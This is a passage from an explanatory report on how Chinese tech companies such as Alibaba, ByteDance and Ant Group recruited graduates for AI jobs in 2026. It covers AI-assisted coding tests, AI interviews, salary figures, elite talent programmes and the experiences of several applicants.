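AI tools may not explain a shift towards AI jobs, because they should also reduce the need for agent developers and AI application engineers, who spend much of their time programming. At Anthropic, machine-learning managers were more likely than software managers to say that they were hiring less because of AI. The tools would raise the AI share of graduate jobs only if they saved more work in other jobs than in AI jobs, or if demand for AI products grew fast enough to make up for the work saved.

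Recruitment for the class of 2028 may help separate the causes. If Alibaba reduces its AI investment and moves graduate jobs back into general software development, the current shift mainly reflected where the company was investing. If AI openings fall but general software jobs do not return, and Alibaba is not cutting graduate recruitment everywhere, AI tools become a more likely reason the software jobs disappeared.

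## What do the companies test for, and what do they pay?

Several Alibaba units and Ant Group let candidates from the class of 2027 use AI tools in recruitment tests, and JD.com has begun using AI to conduct interviews. Most employers pay more for AI jobs than for comparable traditional ones. Pay for AI jobs ranges from about 9,000 yuan a month for people who prepare training data to about 27,000 for engineers who develop language models.

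### Coding with AI tools

陈 reported that Alibaba units including Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen business unit and Cainiao added an "AI coding" question to their written tests. Candidates complete a software project and may use AI tools, but only in a restricted environment. The restriction could make the test fairer by giving everyone the same tools.

Ant Group also allows AI tools in written tests and assesses AI-assisted coding in interviews, according to 0dev's *Ant Group Launches 2027 Campus Recruitment with Over 80% AI-Related Technical Roles*. The page is a short summary and doesn't explain how interviewers judge the coding.

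Some companies choose which AI tool candidates use in interviews. Chen Han, a master's student interviewed for the Yicai magazine article *AI时代的校招变局* (李昂 and 何思锦, 2026), had to complete an interview task on the spot with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She mostly used Kimi, another AI tool, but liked Claude Code enough to add it to her résumé. A candidate who needed longer to get used to an unfamiliar tool would have been at a disadvantage.

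Employers care more about how candidates work with AI than about the final code, according to 北京日报 (Beijing Daily). They want to see candidates break down a request, find faults and improve the result. A traditional programming test reveals less about these skills, especially if an AI tool can write the whole answer.

### How an AI coding task could work

The press reports on Alibaba's test include no sample question or marking scheme. The following example is hypothetical, but it requires the skills that Beijing Daily describes.

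Suppose the brief asks for a program that calculates refunds for an online shop. A customer buys two items, one for 200 yuan and one for 100. The shop takes 30 yuan off orders of at least 300 yuan, so she pays 270. She then returns the 100-yuan item.

An AI tool might write a program that refunds the list price of 100 yuan. The program would run without errors, but a customer who returned both items would get back 300 yuan after paying 270. The candidate could find this fault by testing a return of the whole order.

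To correct it, the candidate has to decide what should happen to the discount, because the brief doesn't say. At least two rules are reasonable:

| Rule | Refund for the 100-yuan item | Refund for then returning the 200-yuan item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the list price (the faulty version) | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Divide the discount in proportion to price | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Cancel the discount if the order falls below 300 yuan | 70 | 200 | 270 |

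The candidate chooses a rule, explains the choice, tells the AI tool to apply it and runs the tests again. An examiner with a record of the session could give marks for noticing the gap in the brief, testing a full return and confirming that the correction worked. Two candidates with identical programs could then get different marks if one had tested the program and the other had accepted the tool's first answer.

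This kind of marking needs more judgement than marking an ordinary programming test, where a computer can check whether the total is 270. The questions may also need frequent updating. If a newer AI tool asks about the discount before writing code, the candidate has less chance to show that they would have noticed the problem.

### Interviews conducted by AI

Companies usually use AI interviews as an early filter. In the 2026 graduate recruitment season, several large companies held sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, mostly inside WeChat, according to an article by Xiao Fang on the news site NetEase. The sessions tested communication, logic and behaviour, but not knowledge of technical subjects or the company.

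Xiao reported that some leading internet companies had about 50 applicants for every place in their 2025 campus recruitment, and that their recruiters had to reject as many as 80% at the first stage. Rejecting 80% would still leave ten applicants for every place. With 50 applicants per place, a company with 7,000 jobs would have 350,000 applicants. Interviewing each for 25 minutes would take about 146,000 hours, a year's work for more than 70 full-time recruiters.

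In November, Beijing Daily described JD.com's new recruitment process without mentioning an interview with a person between the AI interview or written test and the job offer. The newspaper may have left that stage out, since AI interviews elsewhere come before a conversation with a recruiter.

A practice system at Beijing Institute of Technology gives some idea of how AI interviews work. Students choose a job and answer a series of questions. The system scores how fast they speak, whether their answers address the main point, how well they fit the job and whether their clothes are suitable, then reports what they should improve. Employers' systems may use other criteria, but a score based on speech and clothing would be little help in choosing someone to build AI agents.

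Wang Hanming, a student who had AI interviews with two banks, told Beijing Daily that they were less stressful than talking to a person but felt like talking to yourself. Wang could not add anything once the countdown for a question ended. Other graduates complained that they could not ask about benefits, duties or career prospects.

AI can also misjudge a candidate. When Chen Han asked an AI tool to compare her résumé with a job description, it told her she was unsuitable, although she thought she was a fairly good match. She suspected it had given too much weight to a single requirement. This was her own experiment, not an employer's, but a company that used AI to screen résumés could make the same mistake.

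In Nowcoder's spring 2026 survey, 63.4% of employers used AI for all or part of the recruitment process, up from 20.6% in 2024, 今日热点网 reported. That includes screening résumés and searching for candidates, so the share using AI interviews is probably lower.

### What is multidisciplinary AI talent?

Alibaba and Baidu both say they want "multidisciplinary AI talent". Eastmoney describes Alibaba's version as "AI+X", where X is the setting in which the recruit will use AI. An AI product manager in online shopping, for example, might need to know how refunds work and which mistakes would cost the shop money.

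陈 reported that Alibaba also looks for this combination in product managers and designers. Taobao and Tmall Group also promised high-potential recruits a personal career path from implementing technology to designing whole AI systems.

Applicants with a broad background still need technical knowledge. In 51job's August survey, employers prioritized a background in mathematics, statistics and machine learning, according to Du. A philosophy graduate who uses chatbots well would therefore struggle to get most algorithm roles.

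A company can also combine these skills in a team instead of seeking them in one person. Huang Qifan, an academic adviser to the think tank China Finance 40 Forum, said that AI projects work poorly when they have all the necessary specialists but the specialists "don't speak the same language". On this view, an engineer needs to understand a lawyer's concerns well enough to build a system that meets them, but doesn't need a law degree.

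### Why do interviewers ask about workflows and failures?

Interviewers often ask how candidates used AI as well as what they produced, as the literature student found when she applied to Pinduoduo. Peng Xiaomeng, a design student in Beijing who got a job at a smaller technology company, told Beijing Daily that her interviewer noticed the AI videos in her portfolio and asked about her ideas and process.

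A polished video or working app is weaker evidence of skill when an AI tool may have done most of the work. Interviewers can find out what the candidate contributed by asking about the process. Someone who built the project can usually explain what they tried, why an earlier version failed and why they changed it, which someone who only copied an example may struggle to do.

Measured results also help interviewers tell a useful product from a good demonstration. Suppose a candidate tests a refund agent on 200 past requests, finds that it handles 140 correctly, and raises that to 170 by adding a check for discounts. The interviewer can then ask how the candidate chose the requests, what went wrong with the other 30 and whether the change caused new mistakes, none of which would be clear from a two-minute demonstration.

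In *AI人材争奪戦* (People's Daily Online, Japanese edition, 2026), a Tsinghua University graduate using the pseudonym Yu Bai said that interviewers for algorithm roles cared most about the ability to turn a business problem into one that AI could solve. Yu had offers from ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Meituan for the class of 2026. Another Meituan recruit thought that big companies particularly valued innovation and working with others.

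In Nowcoder's survey, 38.0% of the 808 employers that responded said they lacked effective ways to assess AI recruits. They did not know what to test, how to test it or how to make sure the results were accurate. Some of the new tests may therefore be experiments, and companies have not published evidence that people who do well in them become better employees.

### Pay

Nowcoder's survey also found that 78.2% of employers offered higher starting salaries for AI jobs than for traditional jobs at the same level. The figure counts any difference, however small, so it does not measure how much more AI jobs pay.

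The available salary figures cover different groups:

| Job | Pay in yuan | What the figure measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model algorithm engineer | 27,329 a month | Median in 51job's survey | August 2026 | Du |
| Multimodal or deep-learning specialist | Over 26,000 a month | 51job's survey | August 2026 | Du |
| AI data trainer | 8,977 a month | 51job's survey | August 2026 | Du |
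| Graduate AI engineer | 17,038 a month | Average offered on Zhaopin | March 2026 | Shanghai government |
| Algorithm roles at large internet companies | Over 1 million a year | One recruit's account of many of the jobs | Class of 2026 | People's Daily Online |

The highest monthly figure, about US$4,000, is the hardest to interpret. Du calls it a starting salary at the beginning of the article and a median salary later, in a passage about "expected salary and benefits". It could therefore be what employers plan to pay or what job-seekers hope to earn, which may be more than companies are willing to offer.

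Zhaopin's figure is clearer. According to the Shanghai government, it is the average monthly salary in job postings for graduate AI engineers and appeared in a weekly report on the spring recruitment season. But successful candidates do not always get the advertised salary.

The 51job figure is about 60% higher than Zhaopin's, but this doesn't mean pay rose that much between March and August. "AI engineer" is a much broader category than "language-model algorithm engineer", and the two platforms list jobs from different employers. One figure is also a median and the other an average. If five graduates earn 15,000, 15,000, 18,000, 20,000 and 57,000 yuan a month, their median pay is 18,000 but their average is 25,000.

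A monthly salary of 27,329 yuan comes to about 328,000 yuan over 12 months, less than a third of the million-yuan offers Yu described. Annual packages can also include bonuses and shares. Yu was an unusually successful candidate, with offers from several of the largest companies, so most graduates in AI jobs are unlikely to earn that much.

Neither article gives pay for ordinary software jobs from the same survey and date, so these figures can't show how much more AI jobs pay. A direct comparison would also need to account for education, because if more algorithm engineers have doctorates, some of their higher pay may be due to the degree rather than the field.

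Pay varies widely among AI jobs. In 51job's figures, AI data trainers, who prepare and check the examples models learn from, earn less than a third as much as language-model algorithm engineers. Two companies with the same share of AI jobs could therefore offer very different salaries.

Tencent advertises flexible pay with no upper limit for language-model and other advanced AI jobs, Beijing Daily reported. The offer does not show what a typical recruit earns, or whether anyone earns far more than they would at a company with a limit.

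### Elite programmes

The highest offers are often linked to the companies' special talent programmes, which are mainly for students who have already done advanced research or built something notable.

| Programme | Company | Whom it seeks | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliStar (阿里星) | Alibaba | Young researchers in AI and chips | More than 200 recruits since 2011 |
| Seed campus recruitment | ByteDance | Students with deep knowledge of language models and notable work | About 100 from the class of 2027 |
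| Qingyun | Tencent | 2026 and 2027 graduates in six technical fields | – |
| AIDU | Baidu | AI specialists | – |
| Plan A | Ant Group | Science and engineering graduates interested in AI research | – |
| Beidou | Meituan | Technical specialists | – |

AliStar opened to the class of 2027 in late June, more than a month before Alibaba's general recruitment, according to 财经网's *阿里星2027届应届生招募启动 160名顶尖高校学子齐聚杭州* (2026). AliStar covers foundation models, AI infrastructure, large-model applications, and chips and computing. Students from China and abroad can apply through Alibaba's recruitment site or with a referral.

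Alibaba also meets potential recruits at events. On 29 June, 160 students from more than 40 universities visited its Hangzhou headquarters, presented research posters and talked to staff from more than ten business units. The company has held similar events in Beijing, Singapore and Denver. Since 2025, more than 2,000 students have taken part in the series, about ten times as many as AliStar has ever hired.

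The programme has taken about 13 people a year on average since 2011, although recent intakes may have been larger. Thirteen recruits would be about 0.2% of Alibaba's 7,000 openings for the class of 2026, and even 100 would be less than 2%.

The successful recruits Alibaba describes have very strong research records. One published 19 research papers as a student and now leads work on AI models for robots. Another published more than ten papers at leading conferences and now leads the training of a shopping model that covers over 20 languages. The article is company publicity, so these people are probably among AliStar's most successful recruits, and their records are not a minimum for entry.

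Some programmes also accept people without doctorates. Yu joined Meituan's Beidou programme with a master's degree, and Beijing Daily reported that companies were looking for outstanding undergraduates as well as postgraduates. When Ant Group launched Plan A in April 2025, it invited graduates from universities worldwide and said it wanted ambitious, adaptable, altruistic and analytical people.

Besides pay, the companies offer experienced mentors and the chance to work on products with huge numbers of users. Alibaba promises AliStar recruits long-term training and "top-level" resources, but 财经网 reports no salary figure or guaranteed amount of computing power. Access to computing power could matter as much as a higher salary to a researcher who needs thousands of chips to train a model.

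## How did AI applicants fare in autumn 2026?

Some students with AI experience and degrees from leading universities still had no job offer in November 2026, although employers were competing hard for a few specialists. No company, university or recruitment platform appears to have published the number of offers or acceptances for the class of 2027, so it is unclear how common either outcome was.

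Most of the evidence about applicants comes from interviews with eight graduates, most of whom used pseudonyms. 陈丹 and colleagues interviewed five in August, and 子墨 and colleagues interviewed three in November. Both articles are about how hard it had become to find a job, so the journalists may have looked for people who were struggling.

| Applicant | Degree | Internships | Situation when interviewed |
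|---|---|---|---|
| Frida (August) | Bachelor's in Chinese literature, Henan Normal University | Marketing, overseas operations, AI advertising | 40–50 applications, one interview at a big tech company |
| Xiaobin (August) | Master's in software engineering, a 985 university in Beijing | AI agent product at a big tech company | Three or four interviews, waiting for results |
| Dangdang (August) | Bachelor's in computer science, Shanghai | Software development | Two invitations to interview |
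| Daze (August) | Master's in software engineering, a 985 university | AI start-up | Over 20 applications, four or five interviews, no offer |
| Xiaolu (August, class of 2026) | Master's in psychology, a leading university in East China | Several, including ByteDance and Tencent | Full-time product job after an internship |
| Li (November) | Master's in data science, Singapore | Three, one at a big tech company | Hundreds of applications, more than ten interview processes, no offer |
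| Fufu (November) | Master's in AI, a 985 university in the north-east | Two at big tech companies | Preferred state-owned employers |
| Rain (November) | Master's in computer science, City University of Hong Kong | Several, including ByteDance | Two offers, both starting with a trial internship |

### August: the first applications

None of the four students from the class of 2027 interviewed in August reported a full-time offer. It was too early to conclude much from this, because Alibaba and ByteDance had opened their main recruitment drives only about two weeks before the article appeared. But Xiaobin and Daze had been applying since July, when some companies ran early rounds.

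Frida, the literature student who had an interview at Pinduoduo, kept a spreadsheet of her 25 most important applications. Fifteen had been rejected and one or two had led to interviews. The rest were still under review, or she had heard nothing since taking an assessment. Alibaba had turned her down for four of the six jobs she applied for. She had planned to become a teacher or civil servant, but changed her mind when four of five friends in the year above her failed to get public-sector jobs and were out of work.

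Daze had a much stronger technical background, having studied machine learning since the third year of university and worked on language models as a postgraduate. One interviewer asked about a laboratory project that found passages in documents for a language model to use in its answers. The interviewer asked why Daze had split the documents in a particular way, how well the system found the right passages and how it compared with other designs.

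Daze could not answer the later questions because the system had never had real users, so Daze had not faced the problems that appear after a launch. After the interview, Daze removed several projects from the résumé and applied more selectively.

### November: interviews without vacancies

Li had studied biomedicine at a C9 university before moving to data science, and had published three research papers. Li began applying in June, followed up seriously with about 30 companies and got interviews at more than ten. Some companies put Li through an AI interview, a written test, an assessment and three or four further rounds, then said they had no headcount left. Some asked whether Li would consider a different job or an outsourced position.

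Older students told Li that the same résumé would have brought plenty of offers a year earlier. The experience of Yu Bai, the Tsinghua graduate with several offers for the class of 2026, is consistent with this. Yu started applying in early August 2025, according to *AI人才争夺战，百万年薪的应届生都去哪了？* (中新经纬, 2026). But Yu had already done internships related to language models at several companies, including Tencent and the American chipmaker AMD, so the difference between Yu's results and Li's may not be due only to the year they applied.

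Strong AI graduates had trouble in earlier seasons too. In 2023, Sixth Tone interviewed He Qiqi, an AI postgraduate who had interned at ByteDance for six months. The company unexpectedly withdrew the job offer that was due to follow, and she had a similar experience with Tencent soon after. She eventually became an algorithm engineer at NetEase, a games and internet company, but considered the job a compromise.

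Even offer statistics would need careful reading. Both of Rain's offers began with a three-month internship, after which the employer would decide whether to hire Rain permanently. Rain had already started one internship, and the other was due to begin in December, before the first ended. Rain could report two offers in a survey, although neither guaranteed a permanent job.

Offers can come as late as February, and ByteDance accepts further applications from January, so the November interviews do not give final results for the class.

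### How many jobs go to interns?

Li said big tech companies kept most of their places for interns, leaving very few for other students. CnTechPost reported that ByteDance expected to convert more than half of its 7,000 interns to full-time employees.

Suppose it converts 3,500 of them and again wants about 5,000 full-time graduates, the class of 2026 target that Liao (2025), in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%*, reported. The number of jobs left for other applicants depends on how ByteDance counts the interns:

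- If the 5,000 includes converted interns, they take 70% of the jobs and leave 1,500.
- If the 5,000 excludes them, all 5,000 jobs remain open and ByteDance hires 8,500 people in total.

ByteDance has not said which method it uses, and its conversion rate was a forecast from March. No result for the summer appears to be public. Tencent gave no expected conversion rate in its internship notice.

An internship does not guarantee a job. Frida had read online that five summer interns might compete for a single place, or that there might be no places at all. Her manager had promised to help her apply for a permanent job, but she kept applying elsewhere in case she didn't get it.

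Xiaolu, who could not get an AI job at a big tech company, got into one by converting an internship into a job with no firm AI requirement. During the previous year's recruitment she had also applied for AI product jobs, but she had done only one AI product internship and did not get a single interview. She later learned that successful candidates had done two or three such internships at big tech companies or highly valued start-ups.

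### How few jobs are there in model research?

The research teams that build the largest models take very few graduates. 心月 reported roughly 100 places in ByteDance's Seed team. That is about 1.4% of the company's 7,000 internships, or 2% of its 5,000 full-time openings for the previous class.

On its own pages, ByteDance confirms the scheme but not the number of places. In its launch notice, ByteDance Seed (2026) opened the scheme to the class of 2027 at every degree level. Seed also recruited interns, but only students graduating from September 2027 onwards, so the class of 2027 could not use that round of internships to join the team.

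ByteDance has merged Top Seed, Seed's earlier programme for top researchers, into the wider scheme, according to the Q&A in ByteDance Seed's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment*. Candidates usually have three to five technical interviews and one with human resources. They can be in only one application process at a time, so a student with an internship offer from another ByteDance team has to contact the recruiter before applying.

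Top Seed planned to take about 30 new PhDs from the class of 2026, according to 心月 in *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*. The new scheme also accepts people with bachelor's and master's degrees and combines recruitment that used to be separate, so Seed's research recruitment may not have tripled since then.

Seed accounts for only a small part of ByteDance's recruitment of experienced AI staff as well. *字节凶猛* (卫夕, 2026) counted 11,187 advertisements for experienced staff on the company's website on 5 October. A search for "AI" returned 4,791 of them, of which 257, or about 5%, were for Seed. A keyword search can pick up jobs in which AI plays only a minor part.

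According to National Business Daily's *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战* (2026), Maimai's founder, Lin Fan, said in the platform's September report on AI recruitment that most companies needed people who could build AI agents or fit them into the way a business works. He said most had little use for people who train large models. Jobs developing AI applications made up 61% of new AI postings on Maimai from January to July, compared with about 25% for jobs in underlying AI technology.

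The few people who qualify for top research jobs can still attract very high offers. *2026年秋招，要求应届生人均“3年工作经验”？* (凯斯, 2026) quotes a headhunter's account of a new PhD from the University of Science and Technology of China who was ready to accept 620,000 yuan a year in June 2026. A second company then offered about 850,000, and a third hired the graduate for 1.03 million shortly before the planned start date. The timing suggests that the graduate was in the class of 2026. The account is second-hand and comes from someone who recruits such people for a living.

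Graduates can also apply for model-building jobs beyond Seed's 100 places. ByteDance has a separate programme for other areas of technical research and also advertises ordinary algorithm roles. 凯斯 reported that Pinduoduo alone was looking for at least 100 language-model algorithm engineers.

### Why did applicants find it harder?

Li thought AI agents had been so new in 2025 that companies were still working out whom to hire. A relevant degree and a few AI projects could be enough to join a team. By autumn 2026, many agent products had taken shape and competitors were selling similar ones. Companies had fewer new projects to staff, and interviewers asked what specific problem a candidate could solve.

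Shangwen, a young employee of an internet company, noticed a similar change in interviews. In autumn 2025, most interviewers checked whether candidates had the basic skills for the job, but a year later almost every candidate had to describe how they used AI. Shangwen spoke to RUC新闻坊 (2026), a student newsroom at Renmin University of China, for *不会AI还能拿到offer吗？*.

The newsroom also found that 64.3% of the jobs in leading internet companies' autumn recruitment advertisements mentioned AI. Using a narrower definition, the students classed 58.6% of all the jobs as AI-related. The share was 80.3% for technical jobs and 30.3% for non-technical ones. Applicants with no AI experience could therefore be at a disadvantage even outside software, although a mention of AI may mean only that the job involves using a chatbot.

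Employers were also raising their requirements for beginners. 凯斯 reported that many companies had removed jobs for people with less than a year's experience, either replacing the work with AI tools or asking for more senior skills. One employer wanted three years of programming experience from a student seeking an internship. The article gives no count of these companies, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from AI tools.

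#### Skills that lose value

Some interviewees worried that their skills would quickly go out of date. Xiaobin said that writing code by hand in Python or C++ had become less important as AI tools improved, and that an AI job open in 2026 might not exist a year later.

Fufu applied for internships with two well-known practice projects, a food-delivery service and a review site, which she had built from online courses. So many other applicants had built the same projects that she thought interviewers were tired of seeing them. Her first applications, in December 2025, all failed. She received her first internship offer in March 2026 and a second in June.

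She expected demand for AI application developers to last only a few years, because the work was easy for others to learn. She thought graduates without important research papers or algorithm internships were easy to replace. She also said that agent development jobs had become easier to get, while algorithm jobs had become harder to get and paid at least 50% more.

#### University screening

Applicants disagreed about how much their university mattered. Fufu considered her degree her main advantage and said that recruiters rejected people with excellent projects because of where they had studied. Frida found that leading companies in smaller cities were stricter about universities than the big tech companies, which might accept a less famous one if a candidate's internships closely matched the job. The bus maker Yutong, in her home province of Henan, rejected her the day after she applied.

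Job advertisements put more weight on skills. University labels came only eighth and ninth in Maimai's ranking of the most common terms in technical campus jobs, RUC新闻坊 reported.

The ranking is weak evidence about screening, because recruiters can reject applicants over their university without mentioning universities in the advertisement. It also gives no comparison with earlier years. Nowcoder's June finding that demand was concentrating on leading universities is better evidence that screening became stricter, but it does not show how many applicants employers rejected because of their university.

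### If AI postings were rising, why were there so few offers?

AI job postings were rising quickly while these students were looking for work. In its September report, Maimai said that new AI postings from technology and other "new economy" employers in the first seven months of 2026 were up 789% from a year earlier. DeepSeek's rose by 601%. ByteDance posted the most AI jobs, followed by the social media company Xiaohongshu, Ant Group and Tencent.

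ByteDance also had the largest net gain in AI staff, National Business Daily reported. Staff figures are better evidence of hiring than job postings, but these cover people at every stage of their careers, and many of ByteDance's new staff may have moved from other companies. The data also end in July, before most of the big graduate recruitment drives opened.

AI campus postings on Maimai rose much more slowly, by 47.3% from January to May. The gap between 47% and 789% is so large that Maimai may have defined an AI job differently in the two reports. If the definitions match, most of the growth was in jobs for experienced people.

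The total number of new postings could also have fallen while AI jobs multiplied. 凯斯 reported that AI jobs went from one in 40 new postings to one in four. If the number of AI jobs rose 8.9-fold while their share rose tenfold, total postings fell by about 11%. But "one in 40" and "one in four" are rounded, so the total could have stayed about the same.

Employers were still adding AI jobs in November. 央视网 reported that a technology services company at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's job fair had created jobs developing systems with several AI agents and was hiring more people for AI infrastructure. Recruiters at the fairs valued internships on real engineering projects, solid subject knowledge, the ability to work across fields and a willingness to use AI tools.

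According to the same report, applicants see fewer jobs in traditional fields, while employers cannot find suitable people for specialised ones. That fits both Daze's difficulty with a project that had never had users and Li's complaint that companies had no headcount left. More postings would help Daze only if employers were willing to train people who had not yet launched a product.

### How did applicants adjust?

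Some applicants moved from building models to applying them. Dangdang had planned to become a conventional back-end developer but switched to AI applications after seeing how many of the big companies' graduate jobs involved AI. A former student working at one of those companies had advised Dangdang not to insist on an algorithm role. Dangdang built a question-and-answer system for university information and was invited to two interviews, for an AI product assistant job at a big tech company and an engineering job at an AI start-up.

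Xiaobin considered robotics, where companies also need people to develop AI agents and competition seemed less intense. Robotics employers wanted directly relevant internships, and by August it was too late to complete one in time for autumn recruitment, but Xiaobin decided to apply anyway.

Robotics had become popular among job-seekers more generally. In Maimai's September report, 17.4% of respondents most wanted to work for a company making robots or other intelligent hardware, compared with 36.9% for a big tech company and 11.5% for a start-up developing large models. The robot maker Unitree and the drone maker DJI attracted particular interest, as did ByteDance and DeepSeek.

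Li kept applying for technical AI jobs but lowered the salary target from at least 300,000 yuan a year to somewhat over 200,000. Li also began considering game design, and some teams using AI in games were willing to talk. These teams paid less than big internet companies did for technical jobs, but Li thought the work might offer more room for new ideas.

Others showed their skills with a finished product. At a job fair in Haikou, a computer science student called Luo Haoxuan impressed an AI drama company's recruiters by demonstrating a small game he had made with AI tools. 央视网 does not report whether he got a job.

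Long practical experience also helped outside AI. Li Xu, a mechanical engineering student, was the first in his university's class of 2027 to sign with an employer, Beijing Daily reported. He had worked at the same state-owned research institute for more than two years, helping to develop industrial vacuum furnaces.

Fufu's first choices were state-owned companies such as the power grid, the tobacco monopoly and energy companies, followed by banks and then technology companies. During one of her internships, at an e-commerce company, she had worked past midnight every day for a week around a major shopping festival. At the time she was choosing, the big state banks and the national civil service were cutting recruitment.

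She estimated that she might earn five million yuan in ten years at a big tech company, of which she would save two or three million. She doubted she could stay much longer than that, and thought a state-owned employer would be less likely to lay her off.

Many of her classmates had made the same choice. She said those who had interned at big tech companies could usually expect at least one offer from such a company, but many did not sign. Unlike Li, these students could get offers, and their problem was deciding whether the job was worth taking.
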